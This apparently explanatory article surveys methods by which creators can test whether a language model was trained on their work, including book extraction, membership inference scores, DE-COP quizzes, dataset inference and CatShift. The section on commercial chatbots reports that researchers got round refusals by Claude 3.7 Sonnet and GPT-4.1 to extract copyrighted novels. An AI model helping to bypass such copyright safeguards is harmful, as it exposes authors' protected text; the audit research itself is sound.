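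The team then extracted a nearly exact copy of all 304 pages of *Harry Potter* from Llama 3.1 70B, giving the model only the first few characters of the text, the chapter headings and its own earlier output. The model had memorised far less of most of the 200 books, and the boatbuilder can expect a result closer to that for *Sandman Slim*. The heavily memorised books were often famous ones, which other websites quote at length.

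### Books in commercial chatbots

Outsiders cannot compute these probabilities for most commercial models, so they have to work from the output. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) did this with four models in August and September 2025. They gave the model the opening of a book once, then repeatedly asked it to continue. To be safe, they counted only nearly exact matches of at least 100 words. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 refused at first, and the team had to get round the refusals.

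The results for the first *Harry Potter* novel were:

| Model | Share of book reproduced | Longest passage | Cost of the continuation requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 words | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 words | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 words | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 words | $1.37 |

These are single runs with different settings for each model, so the table can't be used to rank them. Most of the team's other experiments recovered 10% of a book or less. Grok 3 reproduced only 1.3% of *A Game of Thrones*, but that was about 3,700 words, far more than anyone needs to show that the passages were in its training data.

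As a control, Ahmed and colleagues used a novel published on 31 July 2025, after the training cutoffs of all four models. None of the models could continue its opening. The experiment is good evidence about those four models, but they all date from 2025, and GPT-6 or Gemini 4 might behave differently.

### Other explanations for a match

The boatbuilder first has to rule out a live web search. Switching search off in a chatbot's settings may be enough, but using the API without search tools is safer. The server log should also show no visits from the company's bots during the test. The boatbuilder can also change a detail on the live page before the test, such as the price of the planks. If the model gives the old price, that price did not come from the current page, though the model could still have found a stored copy.

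A model can also learn a passage from someone who quoted it. In 2025, Cooper and colleagues tested Phi 4, a Microsoft model whose developers say they did not train it on whole copyrighted books, on Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*. The model could complete four short stretches of the book, all of them famous quotations, including passages from the King James Bible and a speech by Barack Obama. A similar problem affects the boatbuilder's sentence about the larch planks, because a forum user quoted the three paragraphs around it. A match with that sentence would show that the model learned the boatbuilder's words, possibly from the forum. A match from elsewhere in the essay would be better evidence that the developer used a copy of the whole page.

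Developers could also point to an experiment by Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*. They trained a model with 1.6 billion parameters and collected about 150,000 passages that it completed exactly, each with a 25-token prompt and a 25-token target. They then deleted every exact copy of these passages from the training data and trained a new model from scratch, which still completed up to 40% of them.

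The explanation for this is mostly mundane, which makes it less of a problem for extraction as evidence. Liu and colleagues searched the original data for a random selection of the surviving passages and found near-copies of every one. When they also deleted any text that shared five consecutive tokens with a passage, the new model completed only about 1%, and much of that was predictable, such as counting in Roman numerals. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) describes a repeat of the experiment with another model, in which many of the memorised passages were software licences and other boilerplate. These results don't suggest that a model will write 50 tokens of distinctive prose by chance. However, a developer can truthfully say it removed a page and still have a model that reproduces it, because a slightly different copy stayed in the data.

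Liu and colleagues also showed that someone could deliberately train a model to reproduce a text without putting its exact wording in the training data. They took recent texts that existing models were very unlikely to have been trained on, made 2,000 garbled versions of each, and trained the models on those. In one version of the test, they replaced about half the tokens at random, and even a model with 500 million parameters learned to complete the original exactly. A search of the training data for the original wording would have found nothing. But making the garbled copies requires the original text, so a creator who claimed that their work was used would still be right.

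A correct summary is far weaker evidence than a reproduced passage. Zhang and colleagues discuss a lawsuit in which authors cited ChatGPT's ability to summarise their books. A model could learn a book's plot from Wikipedia and reviews without any of the book's text. Imitation can also be mistaken for reproduced text. When Ahmed and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 to continue *A Game of Thrones*, it wrote scenes with the right characters and events, but no passage was close enough to the original to count as extraction.

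### When the model reproduces nothing

Models usually fail to reproduce even text that was certainly in their training data. In the OLMo experiment described above, the model completed less than 1% of the 50-token targets from its own training set.

Sometimes the prompt is too short to extract text that a longer one would. Cooper and colleagues could extract about 12.5% of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* from Llama 3.1 70B with 50-token prompts, and nearly 80% with 800-token prompts. The boatbuilder's whole essay is only about 2,000 tokens long, which leaves little room for longer prompts, and they also make lucky guesses more likely.

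A model may also have memorised a passage that it is very unlikely to write. Cooper and colleagues compared *The Da Vinci Code* with a newer Dan Brown novel that Llama 3.1 70B could not have been trained on. After removing quotations from the newer book, they found that 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code* lay in passages to which the model gave a higher probability than anything in the newer book. Only 12.3% lay in passages that the model would probably write exactly within 100,000 attempts. If a passage has a probability of 10⁻²¹, someone sending 1,000 requests a second would need nearly seven times the age of the universe to have a 95% chance of seeing it once.

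Commercial models have refusals and filters that block copyrighted text. GPT-4.1 stopped at the end of the first chapter of *Harry Potter*, but Ahmed and colleagues found that it sometimes refused a request and later accepted the identical one. They also tried *The Duchess War*, a 2012 novel in Books3. None of the four models could continue its opening, the same result as for the control novel, which no developer could have used.

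## Testing a single work that carries no mark

A model trained on the hull essay may predict its text slightly better than it otherwise would, even if no prompt makes the model repeat it. Membership inference tries to detect that difference by computing a score for the text and checking whether it passes a threshold. Most of these scores need grey-box access, so the boatbuilder can compute them for an open-weight model such as Llama but not for GPT-6 Astra.

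### Scores from a single model

The simplest score is the loss. The boatbuilder concludes that the developer used the essay if L(x) is below a threshold τ. But predictable text gets a low loss whether or not a developer used it.

Compression-normalised loss tries to correct for this. It divides the loss by the size of the text after compression with zlib, a common compression program:

score(x) = L(x) / zlib(x)

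A page that repeats one warning ten times compresses to very few bytes. Dividing the page's low loss by that small number raises the score, so the loss looks less suspicious.

Min-K% Prob, which Shi and colleagues proposed in 2023, ignores the easy tokens altogether. An unfamiliar text usually contains some words to which the model gives a tiny probability, and training on the text should raise those probabilities. If S is the K% of tokens with the lowest probabilities, the score is:

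Min-K%(x) = −(1/|S|) · Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁), summed over the tokens in S

K is often 20, so the score for the 2,000-token essay is an average over 400 tokens. Suppose a ten-token sentence ends with the price of the larch planks, and training raises the probability of the price from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100. The ordinary loss falls by only 0.23 because it averages over all ten tokens. The Min-20% score averages over just two, so it falls by 1.15.

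In practice, neither correction helps much. Duan and colleagues tested both on their 12-billion-parameter model, using texts that the makers of the Pile had set aside at random. Min-K% Prob had an AUC of 0.521 and compression-normalised loss had 0.515, compared with 0.513 for the plain loss. Another score, which compares a text's loss with the average loss of slightly altered copies, had an AUC of 0.511.

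### Why the early results looked better

These figures surprised people because earlier papers had reported much higher ones. Shi and colleagues had measured an AUC of 0.74 for Min-K% Prob on Wikipedia text and 0.88 on copyrighted books. The difference came from the choice of comparison texts. Researchers needed texts that a released model could not have been trained on, so they took ones published after its training data ended. The "unused" texts were therefore newer than the "used" ones, and a test could separate them by date without detecting any training.

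Duan and colleagues showed how large this effect could be. They kept the Wikipedia articles that had been used in training but replaced the unused ones with articles created from August 2023 onwards, more than three years after the used ones. The AUC of their best test rose from 0.579 to 0.796, although the model had not changed.

In *Membership Inference Attacks on LLMs are Rushing Nowhere*, Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024) went further and left the model out. They trained a simple classifier to tell the "used" texts from the "unused" ones by counting words. On WikiMIA, Shi and colleagues' Wikipedia dataset, it scored an AUC of 0.99. The most useful words were years, such as 2014 and 2023. On the books dataset it scored 0.94, partly because one group of books contained "didn't" where the other had "did not".

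Careful matching did not reliably solve the problem. One dataset, from Meeus's own earlier work, contained books from Project Gutenberg, a library of out-of-copyright texts. The researchers had chosen two groups with similar original publication dates, between 1850 and 1910. Word counts still separated the groups almost perfectly, because Project Gutenberg had changed the standard text at the beginning and end of its files. When Meeus and colleagues removed the first and last tenth of every book, the AUC was still 0.89.

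By then, researchers had tested at least ten new methods on datasets of this kind. Das, Zhang and Tramèr reached the same conclusion using "blind baselines", classifiers that never query the model. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that one such classifier flagged 94.7% of the WikiMIA texts used in training at a false positive rate of 5%, far better than any method that did query the model.

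Wang and colleagues also devised a fairer comparison. Developers shuffle their data before training, so the texts a model processes early do not differ systematically from those it processes later. If the developer saved a copy of the model partway through training, a tester can compare the texts that copy had already processed with those it had not. Word-based classifiers could not tell the two groups apart, and neither could six published membership tests, including the three described above. On models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, the tests' AUCs ranged from 0.487 to 0.513, and none was significantly better than chance.

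Duan and colleagues found one apparent exception, code from GitHub, where the AUC was nearly 0.7. But Meeus and colleagues got 0.68 on the GitHub files in the same benchmark by counting words. Duan's team had removed files that weren't used in training but overlapped heavily with the training data, and the unused files that remained were unusual.

### Comparing the model with other models

A near-random score could mean that training on a text once leaves no trace, or that it leaves a trace these tests are too crude to detect. To tell which, researchers needed a better estimate of how well the model would have predicted the text without training on it.

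The cheapest estimate comes from a second model, called a reference model:

score(x) = L(x; target model) − L(x; reference model)

If the essay is easy to predict, both losses will be low and the difference will be small. A strongly negative score means the target predicts the essay much better than the reference model does. This was the best of the five tests that Duan and colleagues ran, but its AUC across the Pile was only 0.558. A good reference model is hard to find because it should be trained on similar data that does not include the essay. Developers collect much of the same web, so the reference may have been trained on the essay too.

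The likelihood-ratio attack, or LiRA, replaces the single reference with many models that the tester trains for the purpose. The procedure is:

1. Collect a large pool of texts that includes the essay.
2. Train many models in the same way as the target, each on a random half of the pool, so that about half of them are trained on the essay.
3. Measure the loss of every model on the essay, which gives one distribution of losses for models trained with it and another for models trained without it.
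4. Measure the target model's loss, ℓ, and compute how much better it fits the first distribution than the second:

Λ = p(ℓ | trained with x) / p(ℓ | trained without x)

Suppose the losses average 2.95 with the essay and 3.00 without it, and both follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.03. If the target's loss is 2.94, Λ is about 7, so this loss is about seven times as likely if the developer used the essay as if the developer didn't.

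For years nobody tried this on language models trained on large amounts of text, because it took too much compute. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained more than 4,000 models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters on text from C4. They used 128 reference models for each attack, since doubling that number improved the AUC by only 0.2%.

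LiRA did better than chance, so single works leave a trace. But when the models made one pass over a typical amount of data for their size, the AUC never reached 0.7. It was 0.699 for an 85-million-parameter model and 0.553 for the largest, with no steady trend between them. Repeating the data made detection easier. A 44-million-parameter model gave an AUC of 0.620 after one pass over its full dataset, and 0.744 when it was instead trained twice on half of the data, with the same total amount of training.

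Even these results are probably optimistic for a commercial model. Hayes and colleagues knew the target model's design and training method and could draw on the same pool of data. Their models were also trained on only about 20 tokens per parameter, whereas Ai2 pretrained its small OLMo 2 1B model on about 4,000.

### The best case, measured on OLMo 2

An experiment on that OLMo model came closer to real conditions. In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) repeated the last 50 billion tokens of its pretraining, using Ai2's data in the original order but replacing a small part of it with documents of their own. They had matched these documents in 7,814 pairs by source, length and difficulty, and randomly chose one from each pair to insert. Ai2's published model was an almost ideal reference, because its training data differed only in the replaced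 parts.

The main results cover 4,832 pairs of new documents, each inserted once. Training made the average token in an inserted document about 2.2% more probable, relative to its partner. The inserted document showed the larger gain in 85% of pairs, so the effect is fairly consistent, but it is small compared with the variation between documents. The AUC was 0.767, but at a false positive rate of 1% the test detected only 3.8% of the inserted documents.

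Banaei and colleagues raised that figure to 8.8% by adjusting each score for the noise in that document's tokens, and to 31.4% by also setting a separate threshold for each type of document. Short posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, were much easier to detect than academic papers. However, the team added these refinements after planning the study, and the refinements require comparable unused documents of every type.

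Most outsiders would have a worse reference. When Banaei and colleagues used the published version of the model from just before the final 50 billion training tokens as the reference, the AUC fell to 0.603. The best test that uses no reference had an AUC of 0.566, and no such test caught more than 1.6% of the inserted documents at a 1% false positive rate.

That best score compares each token's probability with the average expected from the model's predictions at that position, which corrects for places where almost any word could follow. *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026) proposes a score with a related correction, which combines the loss with the entropy of the model's predictions (how evenly they spread probability over the possible next tokens). The results on OLMo suggest that such corrections help a little but are far from enough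 to identify a single essay.

### Asking the model to pick out the original

All these tests need token probabilities, but *DE-COP* (Duarte, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) works on any chatbot that can answer a multiple-choice question. It is based on the idea that a model trained on a passage should be better at distinguishing it from paraphrases.

The boatbuilder would divide the essay into about 12 passages of 120 words, have another model write three paraphrases of each, and ask the chatbot to pick the original from the four versions. Models tend to choose some answer positions more often than others, so the boatbuilder would ask about each passage in all 24 possible orders, making 288 questions. The share of correct answers means little until the boatbuilder repeats the test on similar essays that the chatbot could not have been trained on.

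Duarte and colleagues tried this on 165 books. They suspected that developers had used the older ones and assumed that those published from 2023 onwards were unused. On the suspect books, ChatGPT picked the original 72% of the time and Claude 2.1 picked it 73% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. These figures are the share of quiz questions answered correctly, not the share of books correctly identified, though the paper's summary describes the 72% as accuracy in "detecting suspect books". Nobody outside the companies knew which books they had used.

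The comparison of old books with new ones has the same flaw as WikiMIA. To check whether the older originals were simply easier to spot, Duarte and colleagues gave the quiz to ten people, who did slightly better on the newer books. That makes badly written paraphrases a less likely explanation. But a language model may detect differences in style that people miss, and many of the suspect books were bestsellers that other websites quote.

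The best-known use of DE-COP is in *Beyond Public Access in LLM Pre-Training Data* (Rosenblat, O'Reilly and Strauss, 2025), which tested three OpenAI models on 13,962 paragraphs from 34 books by O'Reilly Media, a publisher of programming manuals. Tim O'Reilly, a co-author of the paper, founded the publisher. The first 1,500 characters of every chapter, and all of chapters one and four, were free to read online. The rest was behind a paywall. If a model could pick out the paywalled passages unusually well, OpenAI might have obtained them without permission.

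For each model, the researchers averaged the quiz results for every book, then computed how well those averages separated books published before the model's training cutoff from books published after it. The brackets give the 95% confidence intervals:

| Model | AUC, paywalled text | AUC, free text |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.82 (0.60–0.96) | 0.64 (0.36–0.93) |
| GPT-4o Mini | 0.56 (0.28–0.83) | 0.55 (0.20–0.84) |
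| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.54 (0.28–0.77) | 0.64 (0.39–0.86) |

Only the GPT-4o result for paywalled text is clearly better than chance. An AUC of 0.82 doesn't mean OpenAI used 82% of the books, or that any particular book has an 82% chance of having been used. The intervals are wide because the tests covered so few books. The GPT-4o test compared 19 older books with only five newer ones, according to the list in the paper's appendix.

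Rosenblat and colleagues knew that the dates might explain their result, so they used GPT-4o Mini as a check. It has the same training cutoff as GPT-4o, so they argue that if the newer books differed in style, both models should have shown it. The check is reasonable but not conclusive, because a more capable model may also be more sensitive to style. All the books were in LibGen, a possible source for OpenAI. The researchers also mention a more innocent possibility, that users pasted in excerpts. They call their finding preliminary.

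DE-COP is also becoming less useful as models improve. On books published after their training cutoffs, GPT-3.5 Turbo picked the original 31% of the time and GPT-4o picked it 78% of the time. GPT-4o's rate is higher than ChatGPT's was on the suspect books in 2024, although the two tests used different books and paraphrases. Rosenblat and colleagues estimate that once the rate on unseen books passes 96%, the test may no longer work for single paragraphs. Models released in 2026 may already be close to that.

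### Why nobody can calculate the false positive rate

Better scores would not solve the problem that Zhang and colleagues identify. The false positive rate describes many models trained without the essay, and outsiders cannot train those. Testers therefore keep the one model they have and try other texts:

Pr[T(f, x′) falls in S], over many unused texts x′

The false positive rate estimated from other texts can be very different from the true rate for the essay. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with a hypothetical model. When a developer trains it without the essay, its loss on the essay is 0 half the time and 1 the other half, purely by chance. Its loss on every other unused text is always 1. A test that flags any loss below 0.5 has a 50% false positive rate for the essay, but the boatbuilder would estimate 0% from the other texts.

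The numbers in that example are deliberately extreme. The OLMo experiment suggests that luck in training is a minor problem in practice. Banaei and colleagues compared two runs that used the same data in a different order, and found nearly the same losses on documents that neither run had trained on. Both runs began from the same partly trained model, though, so runs that are separate from the start might differ more.

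The rest of the training data is a much bigger problem. About 90% of the text that Banaei and colleagues inserted came from arXiv, a research-paper site. Papers that they had left out also became more predictable, by about 4% per token, because the model had been trained on others like them. That is more than the 2.3% that a paper gained from being inserted itself. A boatbuilder who found that the hull essay had become more predictable could easily conclude that the model was trained on it, when the real cause was other people's writing about boats. The boatbuilder can't subtract this effect without knowing what else the developer used.

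Choosing better comparison texts helps only in special cases. The hull essay dates from March 2023. If a model's training data ends in early 2026, any text that certainly wasn't used to train it will be about three years newer than the essay and may mention different prices and products. Meeus and colleagues suggest using texts from just before and just after the cutoff. Zhang and colleagues describe a case where this worked, with OpenLLaMA, an open model whose data ends in February 2023. Simple classifiers could not distinguish between arXiv papers from the month before the cutoff and those from the month after.

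That removes most of the date problem but creates others. The method applies only to works published close to the cutoff, so it can't help with the hull essay. A developer may also have last collected a site long before the official cutoff. It would then have used none of the works being tested, even if it used older ones from the same site. The official date may also be wrong, because some developers add newer material later. Recent works are also harder to detect because other sites have had less time to copy them.

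A writer could instead compare the published essay with unpublished drafts, but the published essay can influence other pages that the developer collects. A trap would avoid this problem, but the hull essay does not contain one.

Results from open models don't establish a test's false positive rate on closed models either. Banaei and colleagues could set a threshold with a 1% false positive rate for OLMo because they knew which documents they had left out of training. The same threshold could have a very different false positive rate on Gemini 4, and no outsider could measure it.

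### Whether a score is still useful as a lead

A creator might reply that a test result can be a lead without being proof, just as journalists follow up tips that wouldn't stand up in court. Rosenblat and colleagues similarly think such tests can pressure developers to negotiate but are not sufficient by themselves.

How good a lead is depends on how likely the developer was to have used the work in the first place. If π is that starting probability, the chance that a flagged work was really used is:

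π · TPR / (π · TPR + (1 − π) · FPR)

where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. The table applies this to the detection rates that Banaei and colleagues measured at a 1% false positive rate:

| Starting probability | No reference model (1.6% caught) | Near-ideal reference (3.8% caught) | Near-ideal reference with refinements (31.4% caught) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 0.3% | 0.8% | 6% |
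| 5% | 8% | 17% | 62% |
| 50% | 62% | 79% | 97% |

A result like the one in the right-hand column would be a valuable lead, but it requires a reference model that almost no creator could get. The left-hand column is more realistic for the boatbuilder, and there a positive result raises a 50% chance that the page was used to only 62%. The boatbuilder could probably learn more by finding the page in Common Crawl. A negative result is even less informative if the test misses more than 96% of used works, since it lowers a 50% chance only to about 49%.

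These calculations also assume that the false positive rate is 1%. For a commercial model it could be 5% or 20%, and then a positive result from the test without a reference would not be evidence that the model was trained on the work.

Hayes and colleagues found no correlation between how easily LiRA detected a text and how easily they could extract it, so the boatbuilder can't use high scores to pick out the works most likely to yield long passages.

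Testing a single work is most likely to succeed when the work appears many times in the training data. Banaei and colleagues inserted some arXiv papers repeatedly. At a 1% false positive rate, the test with the near-ideal reference model detected 6% of papers inserted once, 14% of those inserted twice, 41% of those inserted four times and 79% of those inserted eight times. These figures are rough, because each of the repeated groups had only about 100 pairs, but they suggest that a widely syndicated columnist with access to a good reference model could get a useful lead. The test is much less likely to work for an essay published on a single website, unless its author has many similar essays and can pool their scores.

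## Testing a whole collection that carries no mark

Unlike the boatbuilder, a small sailing magazine with 4,000 articles online can run the same weak test on every article and average the results, a method called dataset inference. The average can reveal an effect of training that is too small to see in a single article. But it also reflects every other small difference between the magazine's articles and the texts used for comparison.

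### How averaging strengthens a signal, or a bias

Suppose training lowers an article's score by 0.05σ, where σ is the standard deviation of scores between articles. A test this weak has an AUC of about 0.514, almost the same as the plain loss in Duan and colleagues' experiment. Now suppose the magazine compares the average score of n published articles with that of n similar articles that no developer could have used. The standard error, which measures how much the difference between the two averages varies by chance, is:

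SE = σ · √(2/n)

Quadrupling n halves the standard error, while the expected difference stays at 0.05σ:

| Articles in each group | Standard error | Difference divided by standard error | Typical p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.141σ | 0.35 | 0.36 |
| 1,000 | 0.045σ | 1.12 | 0.13 |
| 4,000 | 0.022σ | 2.24 | 0.013 |
| 10,000 | 0.014σ | 3.54 | 0.0002 |

The size of the smaller group limits the test's precision. If the magazine has 4,000 published articles but only 200 unpublished ones, the standard error is σ · √(1/4,000 + 1/200), or 0.072σ, and the typical p-value is 0.25.

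The calculation gives the same p-value whatever causes the scores to differ. Suppose the developer never used the magazine, but the unpublished articles are 0.05σ harder to predict because they mention newer boats. With 10,000 articles in each group, the magazine would still get the p-value of 0.0002 shown in the table, which would wrongly implicate the developer. Using more articles reduces the random error but not this bias.

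Real biases can be much larger than 0.05σ. In *WildTrace* (2026), membership scores separated maths problems from general questions with an AUC of 0.95, although neither group was in the training data.

### The dataset inference procedure

Maini, Jia and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Dataset Inference*, proposed the best-known version of the test. It works like this:

1. Collect the suspect texts and a held-out set of the same kind of text, which must have stayed private. Divide each at random into two parts, A and B.
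2. Run the A texts through the model and compute 52 membership scores for each, including the loss, Min-K% Prob and comparisons with reference models.
3. Fit a linear model that predicts whether a text is suspect (0) or held-out (1). This gives each score a weight, and the weighted scores add up to one number: s(x) = w₁m₁(x) + … + w₅₂m₅₂(x).
4. Compute s(x) for up to 1,000 of the B texts. Use a t-test, which compares two averages, to check whether the suspect texts score significantly lower than the held-out ones.

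The weights are necessary because different scores are most useful for different types of text. The final test uses only B because the weights partly fit chance patterns in A.

Maini and colleagues tested this on Pythia, a family of open models trained on the Pile. The comparison was fair because the Pile's makers had held out some texts at random. With the 12-billion-parameter model and 1,000 texts, the test detected the training data in all 20 parts of the Pile, often with p-values below 10⁻³⁰. It gave no false positives when neither group had been used for training. But the team counted any p-value below 0.1 as a detection, which allows a false accusation in one of every ten tests on unused text, even if every assumption holds.

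Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert repeated the test on four parts of the Pile and four sizes of Pythia in *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (2026). The test was correct in 28 of 32 cases. In the other four, it failed to detect pages from Common Crawl, the part of the Pile most like an ordinary website.

Dataset inference did worse when the held-out texts were not a random sample. Zarzecki and colleagues tested OLMo 2 on MMLU and DROP, two sets of exam-style questions, each split into a training part and a test part. They used the official test parts as the held-out texts, and these may differ slightly from the training parts in difficulty or style. Ai2 had not trained the model on the training parts, but dataset inference flagged both as training data at all three model sizes.

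### False positives from a single blogger

Holding back a random selection of its own articles may not be enough for a publisher to avoid this. Zhao, Maini and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data*, tried it with 1,400 posts by one blogger. They shuffled the posts and divided them into three groups, then fine-tuned a small Pythia model on the first. They ran dataset inference on the second group, using the third for comparison. The test should have found nothing, because neither of these groups was in the training data, but it gave a p-value of 0.002 with five passages from each post, and below 0.001 with ten or more.

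Zhao and colleagues blame the differences in subject between posts. Random selection should balance these out on average, but the t-test probably underestimated how much imbalance remained. It treats every passage as an independent observation, although passages from the same post share a subject and vocabulary. If a tester takes m passages from each post and their scores have a correlation of ρ, the true variance of the average is larger than the test assumes by a factor of:

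1 + (m − 1) · ρ

With 25 passages per post and a correlation of 0.2, the factor is 5.8, so the true standard error is 2.4 times the assumed one. A reported p-value of 0.001 should then be about 0.1.

The magazine can reduce this problem by averaging the passages within each article, so that 4,000 articles count as 4,000 observations however long they are. It should also keep all the passages from an article in the same part, A or B. But most publishers have not held back a random selection of articles, and they can't do so after publishing everything. Some can't produce new material either. *Blackbox Dataset Inference for LLM* (2025) notes that the source of a dataset may no longer be available, as when a columnist has died.

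### Why unpublished drafts do not solve the problem

Maini and colleagues suggest that authors could use unpublished drafts as the held-out set. A draft has the same author and subject as the published version, and no crawler could have collected it. Zhang and colleagues object that the final version is usually more polished and complete, so a model may predict it more accurately than the draft even without having been trained on it.

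Their more important objection is that publishing a work changes the rest of the web. Suppose J.K. Rowling had picked her hero's name at random, and "Leo Osborne" had been as likely as "Harry Potter". A draft with the other name would then be a perfect comparison text for the published book. Now suppose a developer removes every excerpt of the book from its training data but keeps Wikipedia, reviews and news reports. The published text will still be much more predictable to the model than the Leo Osborne version, because those other pages mention Harry Potter. Dataset inference would then wrongly indicate that the developer had trained on the book.

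Nobody can make a fair comparison, because it would require replacing Harry Potter with Leo Osborne everywhere on the web, changing everything else the book influenced, and retraining the model.

The effect is probably much smaller for an article that nobody discussed, such as one about anchor chains. But the magazine can't measure the effect, and even a small one matters when the test averages thousands of scores. Even a claim that covered every copy and quotation would not account for a review that repeats an article's facts in different words.

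### Generating a held-out set

Zhao and colleagues propose making the comparison texts artificially. Paraphrases from a chatbot won't do, because they are too easy to recognise. When the team used GPT-4, a classifier could tell the paraphrases from the originals with an AUC of 0.99, partly because words such as "remarkable" and "moreover" appeared too often. Their method instead has these steps:

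1. Cut the collection into passages of at most 64 tokens, shuffle them and divide them into two pools.
2. Fine-tune a separate language model, the generator, on the first pool so that it imitates the author.
3. Split each passage in the second pool into a beginning and an ending. Give the generator the beginning and have it write a new ending.
4. Treat the real endings as the suspect set and the generated ones as the held-out set.

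The generated endings still differ slightly from the real ones, so the tester corrects for this by training two classifiers to tell them apart. One uses only the text, and the other also uses membership scores from the suspect model. If the second classifier is significantly better, the scores contain information that the text does not. Zhao and colleagues take this as evidence of training.

On the blogger's posts, the corrected test gave a p-value of 0.01 for the posts used in fine-tuning and 0.13 for unused ones, so it classified both correctly at a threshold of 0.05. This was a fairly easy case, because the team tested the model just after it had trained on the posts. The method also gave the right answers for 16 parts of the Pile. But four of the 16 unused groups had p-values between 0.06 and 0.09, although the paper's text puts all 16 above 0.1. Those four would have been false positives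 at Maini and colleagues' higher threshold.

Zarzecki and colleagues found that the method needs a lot of text. With 2,000 documents from each part of the Pile, it was right in only 12 of 32 cases, fewer than the 16 it would have got by always answering "not trained on". The generated endings were too easy to recognise, perhaps partly because they were 128 tokens long. When the researchers instead used text from Zhao and colleagues, whose generator was trained on nearly all of each part, the test was right in 23 cases and the false positives disappeared. But it still missed nine of the 16 groups that had been used in training, including the Common Crawl pages at every model size. The magazine's collection of 4,000 articles is much closer in size to the 2,000-document experiment.

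Using generated text doesn't resolve Zhang and colleagues' main objection either. If a model trains on a forum post that quotes an article, the real endings become more familiar to it than the generated ones.

Zarzecki and colleagues also tested CoDeC, a method that needs no held-out set. It measures how well the model predicts an article alone, and then after being given another article from the same collection. The extra article usually improves the predictions if the collection is unfamiliar, so if it often makes them worse, the model may have been trained on the collection. In the Pile experiment, CoDeC flagged every group, including those not used in training. It seems to detect a familiar kind of writing, and can't show that a developer used particular articles.

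### Testing the published order

A few collections can be tested against reordered copies of themselves. Suppose the magazine has a web page with 1,000 quiz questions about boats, and the editor shuffled them before publishing. If a model wasn't trained on the page, the published order is no more likely than any other to be the one it rates most probable. Oren, Meister and colleagues (2023) use this in *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* to build a test with a known false positive rate.

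In the simplest version, the tester measures how probable the model finds the questions in their published order, then repeats this for many random orders. The p-value formula is the same as for control passages in an extraction test, with the random orders as the controls, so 99 of them can't give a p-value below 0.01. Oren and colleagues therefore also divide the list into blocks, such as 50 blocks of 20 questions, and shuffle only within each block. For each block they compute:

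s = log p(published order) − average of log p(shuffled orders)

A t-test then checks whether the average of s is above zero. The test can produce very small p-values with only a few dozen shuffles per block.

The guarantee assumes exchangeability, meaning that every order of the items was equally likely before publication. Most creators' collections don't meet this assumption. Blog posts in date order refer back to earlier posts, and a model can guess that a glossary lists "keel" before "mast" without having been trained on the glossary. Quiz questions, tips or short reviews can meet the assumption if the creator shuffles them before publishing them. They should also be on one page, because developers shuffle their documents and may separate items on different pages.

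Quotations are much less of a problem here. A forum user who copies three questions doesn't reveal the order of the other 997.

The test's main weakness is low sensitivity. Oren and colleagues trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on Wikipedia text plus ten sets of questions, each repeated a known number of times. The three sets that appeared once had p-values of 0.16, 0.46 and 0.48, so the test detected none of them. With ten copies, the p-values were below 10⁻¹⁰. In a further experiment, the test became reliable at around four copies. The magazine's quiz page would therefore probably need to appear on several sites, with its questions in the same order, before the test could detect it.

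### CatShift

The methods above all need token probabilities. *Hey, That's My Data!* (Xiong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced CatShift, which works from generated text alone, though the tester must be able to fine-tune the model.

The magazine would divide its articles into a test group and a fine-tuning group, and cut each article in half. It would ask the model to continue the first halves of the test articles, fine-tune the model on the other group, and ask for the same continuations again. It would then measure how much the continuations had changed and compare this with the change for a collection the developer could not have used.

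A larger change is evidence of training. Xiong and colleagues argue that fine-tuning on familiar text restores what the model had partly forgotten, while unfamiliar text has a weaker and less consistent effect. This is plausible, but they offer it as intuition and have not proved it.

On the 22 parts of the Pile, CatShift distinguished text used in training from unused text with an AUC of 0.979 for a 410-million-parameter Pythia model and 1.000 for a 20-billion-parameter model. At a threshold of 0.1, it detected 15 of the 22 used groups in the smaller model, with no false positives. These results are strong, but the comparison texts were random samples from the same sources.

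The evidence from a commercial model is weaker. For GPT-3.5, the p-value was 0.00006 for books that OpenAI was thought to have used and 0.71 for newer books. But both groups of books came from Shi and colleagues' dataset, and Meeus and colleagues could tell the groups apart by counting words. A difference in date or style might therefore explain some or all of the result.

CatShift is also harder to use now. The GPT-3.5 test cost about $156, which a small publisher could afford, but on 7 May 2026 OpenAI barred organisations that had never fine-tuned a model from starting. Existing active customers can continue only until 6 January 2027, according to a notice quoted in *OpenAI's self-serve fine-tuning availability*, a post on its developer forum. The software company Tessl says business customers can still fine-tune Gemini through Google's Vertex AI and Claude through Amazon Bedrock. A result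 would apply to the version the customer can fine-tune, which may not be the latest.

### Estimating how much of a collection a developer used

Dataset inference gives a yes-or-no answer, but a photographer with 1,000 pictures online may want to know whether a developer used 50 of them or 900. *Dataset Usage Inference without Shadow Models or Held-out Data* (Łapacz, Pawlak and colleagues, June 2026) describes a way to estimate what share of a collection was used to train an image generator.

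Their method treats the collection as a mixture. If π is the share that the developer used, the distribution of membership scores s across the collection is:

p(s) = π · p(s | used) + (1 − π) · p(s | unused)

To estimate how unused pictures would score, the tester uses a different type of image generator to make a variation of each photograph. The tester also passes the originals through part of the same software, so that both sets have similar digital artefacts. Nobody knows the scores of the used pictures, so the tester estimates π from the part of the collection's scores that the scores of unused pictures don't account for.

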